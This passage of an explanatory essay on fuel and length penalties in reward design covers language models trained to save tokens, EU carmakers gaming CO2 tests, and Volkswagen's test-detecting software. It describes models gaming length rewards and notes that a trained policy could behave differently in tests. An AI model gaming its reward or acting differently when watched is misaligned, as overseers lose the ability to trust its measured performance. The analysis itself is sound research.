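None of these experiments started with a reward that had both a goal term and a fuel term, then deleted the goal term and continued training. Someone may have run such a test, since the literature on robot training is very large, but the nearest cases differ from it. Li and Shi's proof-writing model collapsed when they penalized errors and gave no reward for finishing, but they hadn't first trained it with both terms. Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin controller trained on a proxy that favoured low cost from the start. Brown and Young changed the reward partway through training, but they replaced one goal with another.

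Their mazes could be adapted for the test. A policy earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. Deleting only the 1 point would probably have little effect. Without discounting, a policy that arrives on its tenth step loses 0.9 points and one that never arrives loses 20, because bumping into a wall is penalized as much as moving. The penalty is therefore for time, as in MountainCar. To make it a penalty for fuel, the researchers would have to let the policy wait without losing points and penalize only movement.

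They could then train several policies with both terms until they reliably arrived, and make four copies of each:

- One continues training with the full reward.
- One continues with only the fuel charge.
- One continues with a reward of zero at every step, to show how much a policy drifts when training gives it no direction.
- One stops training and runs unchanged.

According to the worked example, the best policy under the fuel charge alone is to stay put, but the example doesn't show how long training would take to turn a policy that already arrives into one that stays put. A single pause saves no fuel if the policy then completes the trip, and a reliable policy seldom fails to arrive, so training would have few examples of the savings from staying put. For some time, the policy might use less fuel by cutting out unnecessary moves while arriving just as often, and engineers who tracked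 only fuel use would see continuous improvement both then and after arrivals began to drop.

The researchers should therefore record arrivals and fuel use at every stage, and repeat the test with several fuel weights and amounts of random exploration. They should also run a version like the refrigerated van example, in which waiting uses fuel and arrival still ends the episode. They could then restore the goal term and retrain a policy that had stopped moving. If it starts arriving again within a few updates, it probably kept its ability to navigate. If it takes as long as an untrained policy, training on fuel alone either destroyed that ability or left the policy exploring too little to use it.

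## Language models trained to save tokens

Language models provide another set of experiments on fuel terms, because developers often train them to give shorter answers. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token takes computing power. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can use thousands of tokens on trivial questions. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, point out that this wastes computing resources, slows responses and makes the models harder to use in real products.

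Developers therefore charge for length. The correct answer is the destination, tokens are the fuel, and an answer of a few tokens with no working is the equivalent of a parked vehicle. A typical reward is

reward = 1 (only if the answer is correct) − *w* × number of tokens

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested this reward on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with *w* = 0.005. Within 50 training steps, the average answer to a set of school mathematics problems shrank from 78 to 29 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

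The weight on length explains this result. The original answers earned an average of 0.539 points for correctness and lost 0.392 for length, leaving about 0.15. The shorter answers earned 0.356 and lost 0.147, leaving about 0.21, so training had raised the reward as written. On a harder set of problems, where the model started with 15.3% accuracy and 97 tokens per answer, the average reward before training was about −0.33. An almost empty answer would have scored better, just as the delivery vehicle scored better by staying in the depot when the trip was long.

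### One batch, worked through

Most of these experiments use group-relative training, the method mentioned earlier that scores each attempt against others at the same task:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose an answer loses 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, and the model writes four answers to each of two questions. It gets two right on the easier question and none on the harder one.

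| Question | Answer | Tokens | Reward | Score | Score at a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Correct | 2,000 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Easier | Correct | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Easier | Wrong | 1,000 | −0.1 | −0.76 | −0.98 |
| Easier | Wrong | 3,000 | −0.3 | −1.19 | −1.02 |
| Harder | Wrong | 1,000 | −0.1 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Harder | Wrong | 2,000 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
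| Harder | Wrong | 3,000 | −0.3 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Harder | Wrong | 4,000 | −0.4 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

On the easier question, both correct answers get positive scores, and length only adjusts them. On the harder question, every answer is wrong and only length separates their scores, so training reinforces the shortest one. It reinforces that wrong answer more strongly than it reinforces the best correct answer to the easier question.

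Reducing the weight doesn't help on the harder question, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the differences between rewards. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *LEAD* that the weight cancels in this way whenever a group's answers are all wrong or all correct. By contrast, a lower fuel weight might at least have slowed a vehicle's drift towards parking.

Groups with no correct answer come mainly from hard questions. If the model writes 16 answers to a question, all 16 are wrong about 3% of the time when each has a 20% chance of being right, and about 44% of the time when each has a 5% chance.

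One way to restore the weight's influence is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own. In the example, the shortest wrong answer to the harder question would then score 0.45 at the full weight and 0.04 at a tenth of it. Another way is to discard groups whose answers are all wrong or all right. The filter has to be based on correctness rather than reward, since the rewards in an all-wrong group still differ by length. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) makes this point and describes a real search agent whose answers shrank from about 24 characters to about 7 under a hand-tuned reward.

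### Collapse after early gains

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-1.7B with 11 different rewards. Each run lasted 1,200 steps, with 16 answers per question. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems and used an average of 5,553 tokens per answer.

One reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.3 points for length, whether the answer was right or wrong. By step 400, the model used 3,279 tokens and still solved 86.8% of the problems. By step 1,200, it used 561 tokens and solved 68.0%.

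The weight doesn't seem to explain this failure. Judging by the test results, the average reward rose from about 0.69 before training to 0.75 at step 400, then fell to 0.66 by the end. The Llama model had moved to a policy that earned more reward, whereas this one reached a good policy and then moved to one that earned less. Engineers who saw only the final answers could easily confuse the two failures, as with the robot that sank into a crouch.

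Lee and colleagues blame the problem on the length penalty for wrong answers. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty steadily favours shorter wrong answers, and in all-wrong groups it is the only signal. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps every score in a group of 16 below 4, so they are wrong to describe the scores in all-wrong groups as growing without limit as the answers become similar in length. However, a difference of a few tokens can count as much as a difference of thousands.

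The researchers tested their explanation by giving correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 points for brevity and varying a separate penalty on wrong answers. The model collapsed at all three penalty weights they tried (0.01, 0.05 and 0.10), the smallest of which was a thirtieth of the weight on the bonus.

| Penalty weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 tokens | 65.4%, 1,005 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
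| 0, one run | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.0%, 2,977 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| 0, another run | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens | 67.8%, 970 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The printed formula for these runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. If the training code matched the formula, the penalty would have encouraged longer wrong answers, and the bonus for short correct answers is a more likely cause of the collapse. With another reward, which gave every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, accuracy still fell to 55.8%.

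The run that collapsed with no penalty on wrong answers shows that penalizing the length of correct answers can be enough to cause a collapse. Lee and colleagues attribute this collapse to over-compression. Once a model gets nearly every answer in a group right, the answers again differ almost only in length, and training keeps reinforcing the shortest. Even the run that didn't collapse did worse on harder tests, with accuracy falling from 55.3% to 33.2% on a set of olympiad problems.

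*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) proves a related result for a reward that applied the length term only to correct answers. Long correct answers began to get negative scores once more than two-thirds of a group was correct. For example, suppose a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 1.5. If a group of ten has seven short correct answers, one long correct answer and two wrong ones, the average is 1.15. The long answer is below average, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct. Vollmer fixed the problem with a one-line clamp.

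### Two kinds of collapse

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, distinguish length collapse, in which answers get drastically shorter while the reward keeps rising, from training collapse, in which length and reward both fall. By the estimates above, the Llama model resembles length collapse, and the plain penalty in Lee and colleagues' experiment ended in something closer to training collapse.

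In their most extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with an existing length reward based on a cosine curve. Across five tests, answers averaged about 9 tokens and accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 697 tokens and 15.9% when they trained the same model for correctness alone. On a science test with four options per question, the model scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give. Another model trained with this reward answered an algebra question correctly but gave only the final answer, which they interpret as rote memorisation.

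Very short answers can have causes other than a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary group-relative training. Adding a reward for reasoning quality without a length penalty made answers grow out of control, and length stayed stable only when training included both.

### Making the charge depend on correctness

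The simplest remedy is to reward brevity only in correct answers. Wang and colleagues multiply correctness by one plus a bonus for concise working, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is. When they used a weighted sum instead, correctness on held-out problems fell by 9.8%. *FrogNano* (2026) applies a similar rule to a coding agent. A successful run can use a certain number of tokens without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the excess ratio.

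Lee and colleagues' remedy also responds to accuracy during training. It rewards brevity only in correct answers and gives that reward a small weight at first. The weight rises by 2% at each update while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than 2 percentage points. The remedy also compares each answer's length with a running average for correct answers, so the target gets shorter as the model becomes more concise.

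The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that alternates between phases with and without a token budget. In the budgeted phases, the limit applies to a problem only when the model's average accuracy on it exceeds a threshold. The developers added the unbudgeted phases because models trained under rigid budgets often failed to make use of extra tokens later, even on problems that needed them.

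A fixed token budget can be too tight for hard problems and too loose for easy ones. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives correct answers a bonus of α divided by the square root of their length. With α = 4, cutting an answer from 600 to 300 tokens raises the bonus by about 0.07, while cutting one from 10,000 to 7,000 raises it by less than 0.01. Wei and colleagues instead set each problem's target length to the average for the model's correct answers. If there are none, the target becomes the maximum length, which removes the incentive to give up quickly.

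Scaling the length penalty to a question's difficulty doesn't by itself prevent training collapse. The collapse that Wang and colleagues observed came from a reward that already did this.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers have paid too much attention to penalty design and too little to the training method. They gave zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. With ordinary group-relative training, accuracy on a set of competition problems kept falling. When they scaled scores by the whole batch, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. They then relaxed a limit on how far each update could raise the probability of rare words such as "wait", and discarded questions where all 16 answers earned the same reward. Together, these changes restored all the lost accuracy. With the same training method, more elaborate penalties only traded accuracy against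 length.

This supports their argument, but the penalty was also lenient. A correct answer of 3,900 tokens received the same reward as one of 100, so the model gained nothing by shortening an answer that already met the limit. Even so, before they discarded the uniform groups, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

### Savings at little or no cost

Several of these methods saved a great many tokens without much loss of accuracy.

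| Method | Model and test | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-7B, average of five tests | 7,747 to 2,405 | 68.0% to 69.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, 500 mathematics problems | 5,553 to 2,134 | 88.8% to 88.4% |
| Ling and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 7B, 500 mathematics problems | 4,141 to 1,906 | 92.4% to 91.3% |
| Ling and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 7B, school problems | 1,629 to 218 | 92.6% to 90.1% |

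The Kimi developers report 25–30% fewer tokens with a negligible effect on performance, in a much larger model.

Ling and colleagues' model saved tokens selectively, keeping a separate thinking section in all 30 of its answers to the hardest competition problems but in only 26 of 1,319 answers to school problems. The four-legged robot that lifted its feet higher on rough ground was similarly selective. But when Ling and colleagues raised α to 10, accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell to 78.9%. They had also tried the usual group-relative scoring but abandoned it because dividing by the standard deviation made the model concentrate on length.

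Averages can hide losses on hard problems. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the hardest problems, those at level five, fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The results for their remedy also come from a single run. One of the two runs with a fixed bonus given only for correct answers avoided collapse too, so one success doesn't show that the remedy is reliable.

Not all of the savings came from the length terms. When Lee and colleagues rewarded correctness alone, answers still became 26% shorter with no loss of accuracy. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) suggests a reason: training with a low limit on answer length can lead a model to give shorter answers even without a length reward.

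A plain penalty can work too. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracted up to half a point for length in a task with only two possible answers, and found that this balanced accuracy and length "surprisingly well". The choice of unit to penalize also matters. In *Beyond Token Length* (2025), a model penalized per token reached 64.2% accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems, while one penalized per paragraph reached 92.0% but gave answers more than twice as long.

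### If nobody can check the answers

All of these remedies depend on checking whether answers are correct. The checks determine which answers earn a brevity bonus, when a budget applies, or which groups the algorithm keeps. If the checks stop, the effect depends on what the software records in place of their results.

| Reward | Missing checks count as wrong | Missing checks count as correct |
|---|---|---|
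| Length charge on every answer | The shortest answer scores best | The shortest answer scores best |
| Brevity bonus for correct answers only | All answers tie | The shortest answer scores best |
| Budget for correct answers, with no bonus below it | All answers tie | All answers within the budget tie |
| Any of these, discarding groups with uniform correctness | No groups remain to train on | No groups remain to train on |

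If the delivery company gave the fuel bonus only for confirmed deliveries, the vehicle would stop earning it when confirmations stopped. But if the software counted unconfirmed trips as successful, the vehicle could earn the bonus while parked. Adjusting the weight automatically carries a similar risk. If the accuracy reading in Lee and colleagues' method froze at its last value, the controller would detect no drop in accuracy and keep raising the weight.

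Developers could use another signal to control the gate, such as the majority votes and confidence scores that led to collapse in training without checked answers. Output length alone can't control it. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that recommends search queries, explains that a short output may mean the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Under continued pressure from a fixed penalty on length, the model stopped reasoning before it could reliably base its queries on the input.

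Developers often score answers to open-ended tasks by quality instead of marking them right or wrong. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applied the same length adjustment to the same stored answers under two kinds of scoring. The adjustment reversed the direction of training for 0.30% of answers with pass-or-fail scores and 11.73% with graded scores. When two answers have similar quality scores, a modest length adjustment can change which one training favours.

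### How far the comparison with vehicles goes

In both language models and robots, a penalty for resource use that is harmless on easy tasks can be too high for hard ones. Designers in both fields use caps and gradually adjusted weights for much the same reasons.

But the language models in these experiments could usually solve many of the problems before the length penalty was added, and they could cut thousands of tokens of repeated checking with little effect on accuracy. A robot that can't yet walk has no such waste to cut, so an energy penalty is more likely to stop it from learning to walk.

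Very short answers are also not quite like parking, because a parked vehicle never delivers anything, while a model that writes only a final answer is sometimes right, through memory or luck. Its accuracy may therefore fall to a low level instead of zero, and on easy questions it may show no drop at all.

The weight cancels because training scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Robot training usually combines experience from many situations before any scaling, so a small energy weight has a small effect.

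When every answer in a group is wrong, the update for that question is the same as if the reward had never included correctness. This is the nearest equivalent to deleting the vehicle's goal term. But the model is still rewarded for correct answers to other questions in the batch, so these experiments show what happens when the goal signal is missing some of the time. A vehicle trained on fuel alone would never be rewarded for reaching the customer.

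## Fuel targets given to firms and people

Firms and people also respond to fuel targets, and European carmakers have a long public record of doing so. In 2009 the European Union adopted carbon dioxide standards for new cars, which limit the average emissions of the cars each manufacturer sells, as measured in a laboratory test. For a given fuel, carbon dioxide per kilometre is proportional to the fuel burnt, so these standards are in effect fuel targets. The regulator wants cars to burn less fuel on the road and uses the laboratory figure as a proxy, while the optimiser is the carmaker, whose engineers can read the rules of the test.

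### The gap between the test and the road

Researchers usually express the gap as the percentage by which on-road emissions exceed the official figure. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, report that it grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. If a manufacturer had cut a model's official consumption by 29% over that period, from 7 litres per 100 kilometres to 5, and the model had the average gap in both years, its on-road consumption would have fallen by only 6%, from about 7.3 litres to 6.9.

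The fleet as a whole did somewhat better than that. Between 2009 and 2020, average emissions fell by 26% under the old test and by 12% on the road. There was therefore some progress towards the goal as firms optimised the proxy, but less than half as much as the official figures suggested.

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) attributes the growing gap to gaming, meaning that firms improved the measure instead of what it was supposed to measure. A research brief of the same title on this work puts the average gap above 50% for 2014 models, estimates that about 65% of the fuel savings measured in laboratories since the policies began were false, and cites Goodhart's law. Estimates differ partly because the gap depends on who is driving. Díaz and colleagues note that company cars tend to have gaps about 8 percentage points larger than private cars.

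The timing supports the gaming explanation. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on fuel ratings, and the gap became large after governments began to tax and regulate cars based on those ratings. But timing alone can't rule out other causes, such as heavier traffic or more use of air conditioning.

The International Council on Clean Transportation's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) found that the gap grew most in the EU between 2001 and 2014 and comparatively little in the United States. It credits American enforcement, which included penalties for manufacturers that misstated fuel economy, while the EU had no central authority that could order recalls or impose fines. The two markets also differ in their cars, tests and targets, so enforcement may explain only part of the difference.

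Whether a proxy has failed can depend on whose objective we compare it with. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming saved manufacturers money, and enough of the saving reached buyers through lower prices that they gained on balance, even when the ratings misled them. But the climate didn't benefit, because emissions fell by less than they appeared to. The research brief values the difference at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, at a cost of $40 per ton of carbon.

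More efficient engines do not necessarily lower fuel use, even when no one games the targets. The EU's auditors found that over about ten years, on-road CO2 emissions stayed constant for diesel cars and fell by only 4.6% for petrol cars. According to Insurance Journal's *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen* (2024), they concluded that heavier cars and more powerful engines outweighed the efficiency gains.

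### A better test and a second meter

In 2017, the EU began replacing the old test with one designed to represent ordinary driving better. Among cars registered in 2018, the average gap was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one, according to fuel records that German drivers uploaded to a website.

Most of this improvement came from higher official figures rather than cleaner cars. According to the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), the new test produces emission figures about 21% higher than the old one for the same cars. A car that emitted 100 grams per kilometre in the old test and 140 on the road would have an official figure of 121 under the new test. The gap would fall from 40% to 16% without any change to the car.

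Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance. In the Commission's first results, which covered cars registered in 2021, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more, or 21.2% for the two together. But the sample included only about 7% of the cars registered that year. Two manufacturers supplied over 40% of it, and its petrol and diesel cars were about 7% heavier than average.

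Díaz and colleagues estimate a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023, using data from about 8 million cars, weighted to match registrations. These figures cover petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that drivers can't plug in. The German website gives lower figures of about 11–12% for the same years, probably in large part because its users mostly drive private cars. Both sets of figures rose slightly, although the website's levelled off in 2024.

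The gap varied among manufacturers facing the same test. From 2021 to 2023, it averaged 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. The target alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the gap, but we can't tell from the meter data how much of the difference comes from engineering, the kinds of customers each make attracts, or gaming.

Like the second fuel meter that engineers could keep out of training, the on-board meter is used only to check the result, but its readings may later affect whether manufacturers meet their targets. EU law already requires the Commission to study a correction that would adjust manufacturers' emission results from 2030 if the gap grows. Díaz and colleagues propose lowering each manufacturer's future targets to make up for the excess, and think this could begin in 2027. Manufacturers would then have a reason to reduce fuel use on the road, as the regulator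 wants, but also to influence the meter. Regulators would need another check on the meter's accuracy, such as comparing its readings with the fuel that drivers buy.

### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the driver can charge from the mains and an engine that burns petrol or diesel. Its official emissions depend on the utility factor, the share of its distance that regulators expect it to cover on electricity. Regulators take this share from a curve that gives a higher share to cars with a longer electric range, rather than observing it for each car.

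Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre when running on its engine and nothing when running on its battery. If the curve gives it an assumed electric share of 80% of distance driven, its official figure is 32 grams. If its owner drives only 40% of the distance on electricity, the car emits 96 grams, three times the official figure. If the manufacturer fits a larger battery and the assumed share rises to 90%, the official figure halves to 16 grams. The car's actual emissions stay at 96 grams unless the larger battery changes how the owner charges or drives it.

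This resembles the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the manufacturer can change the official figure, without cheating, while the behaviour that saves fuel stays the same. The Commission concludes from the meters that owners charge these cars and drive them electrically much less than the test assumes.

In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed the official meter data for more recent cars.

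| Plug-in hybrids registered in | Official emissions, g/km | On-road emissions, g/km | On-road divided by official | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 139 | 3.5 | European Commission |
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 4.9 | T&E |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 | T&E |

Official emissions fell by about 40% between the first row and the last, while on-road emissions rose slightly. The samples differ in size and in the makes they include, so the small rise may not be real, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Using the larger dataset and their own weighting, Díaz and colleagues also find that the gap grew rapidly. They estimate that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 exceeded their official figures by 265%, and those registered in 2023 by 401%.

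T&E estimates that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emit only 14% less than conventional cars, compared with 17% less a year earlier. Its analysis uses the most recent official dataset, which the European Environment Agency published in September (EEA, 2026).

These cars distort the figures for the whole market. Official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that on-road emissions fell by 15%. Excluding fully electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and on-road emissions by only 1%. Those last figures still include plug-in hybrids, which lower the official average far more than the on-road average.

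Correcting a proxy can be politically difficult even after regulators have measured its error. The Commission had planned to update the utility factor in late November 2026 to bring it closer to real driving. It has since decided to postpone the change to January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). EU governments and the European Parliament can still object.

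The Commission argues that the delay will give manufacturers time to invest and encourage longer electric ranges. A longer range allows more electric driving, but under the old curve the manufacturer gets the credit whether or not the owner plugs the car in.

### Adding weight and recognising the test

A fuel target can also distort something the regulator never meant to change. Japan's fuel-economy standards eased in steps as a car's weight increased. Suppose cars just below a step must travel 18 kilometres per litre and cars just above it only 16. A manufacturer whose car falls slightly short of 18 can make it comply by adding a few kilograms, even though the extra weight makes it burn more fuel.

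Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for this in the weights of cars on the Japanese market. Cars bunched just above the steps, whereas the number of models should change smoothly with weight if manufacturers ignored the steps. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of cars heavier in response to the policy, by 110 kilograms on average.

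The clustering of cars just above a regulatory threshold is stronger evidence of a response to incentives than the growth of the European gap. Traffic and driving habits could raise fuel use across Europe, but they would not explain the clustering. The same risk applies to a delivery vehicle whose fuel budget grows with its load. If the policy decides what to load, training could favour carrying unnecessary parcels.

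Volkswagen is the clearest adversarial case. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory tests from signals such as steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. American regulators made this public in September 2015. The software concealed nitrogen oxide emissions, not fuel use, so it doesn't explain the fuel gap. Volkswagen's engineers wrote it on purpose, whereas a trained policy could come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, but only if its inputs distinguish a test from normal use and training rewards the difference.

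### Airline captains who saved fuel

Fuel targets don't always do harm. *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2020) reports a field experiment with 335 captains at Virgin Atlantic. For eight months, the airline measured three fuel-saving practices: adjusting the fuel load to the aircraft's final weight before departure, flying efficiently, and shutting down an engine while taxiing after landing.

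The researchers randomly assigned the captains to four groups. All the captains knew that the airline was monitoring their fuel use, and the first group received nothing more. Captains in the second group received regular reports on their own performance, and those in the third also received personal targets. Captains in the fourth received targets too, and each target they met earned a donation to charity.

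Captains who received reports or targets saved more fuel than those who were only monitored. An earlier version of the study estimated the total saving from these treatments at 266,000 to 704,000 kilograms of fuel over the eight months. Monitoring alone also seems to have had a large effect, but the evidence is weaker because there was no unmonitored group for comparison during the same period. Job satisfaction also improved.

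One possible explanation is that the captains were still responsible for flying safely and reaching the destination. They could refuse to save fuel whenever doing so seemed unwise, and neglecting either duty would have had far more serious consequences for them than missing a fuel target. In the terms of the worked example, their reward still included a very large goal term.

The experiment can't confirm this, because the captains in every group had the same responsibility. Other features of the design could also explain the result. The captains received no extra pay for saving fuel, so the pressure on them was mild. The targets also covered specific practices within a normal flight, and the airline decided which flights would operate, so a captain couldn't meet the targets by leaving the aircraft at the gate. Similarly, a planner restricted to routes that end at the customer's door can't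 save fuel by parking.

An airline could separate these explanations by varying the size of the reward while leaving the captains' duties unchanged. If large rewards led captains to load too little fuel or skip sensible detours, responsibility alone would not be enough protection. Researchers could run that test more safely in a flight simulator.

### When the measure becomes the aim

A carmaker that games a fuel test knows that its cars burn more fuel on the road than their rating suggests, but people can also lose sight of a target's purpose. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials learn to follow rules because the rules serve some purpose, then come to value following them for its own sake, even when doing so defeats the purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal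 value".

Accounting researchers call a similar effect surrogation. When a firm wants satisfied customers and measures satisfaction with a survey, a manager may start to make decisions as if the score were the goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) tested this in *Lost in Translation*, a controlled experiment in which participants acted as managers. Those whose pay depended on a single measure of the firm's strategy were more likely to treat the measure as the strategy. Basing pay on several measures of the same strategy weakened the effect.

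If regulators stopped using the laboratory fuel figure, a carmaker that had been gaming it would have no further reason to do so, but an official who had come to value the rule itself might go on following it. Removing a bad fuel target should therefore stop the gaming sooner than it changes the official's behaviour.

In this respect a planner is like the carmaker, and a policy that is no longer being trained is like the official, although the policy can keep a habit without valuing anything.

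### What carries over to trained policies

The evidence from firms is most relevant to faulty measurement. Carmakers improved their cars' fuel ratings faster than the cars themselves, and made cars heavier when a rule rewarded weight. Neither result depends on the optimiser being human, so a system in training could learn to exploit similar flaws in its reward.

These cases provide much less evidence about parking, because in all of them the fuel target was added to work that people still had other reasons to do. A carmaker could have met any fuel target by selling cars that didn't move, but nobody would have bought them. Customers supplied a strong goal signal that was missing from the emission rules, as the captains' duties did at the airline.

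The European record also indicates how an operator could detect a learned controller that saves energy at the expense of its task. An energy meter gives the same good reading whether a heating controller has become more efficient or has let the rooms go cold. The operator would need separate records of room temperatures in similar weather before and after the controller took over. European regulators could not measure the gap on millions of cars until they required a second meter, twelve years after setting the first targets.
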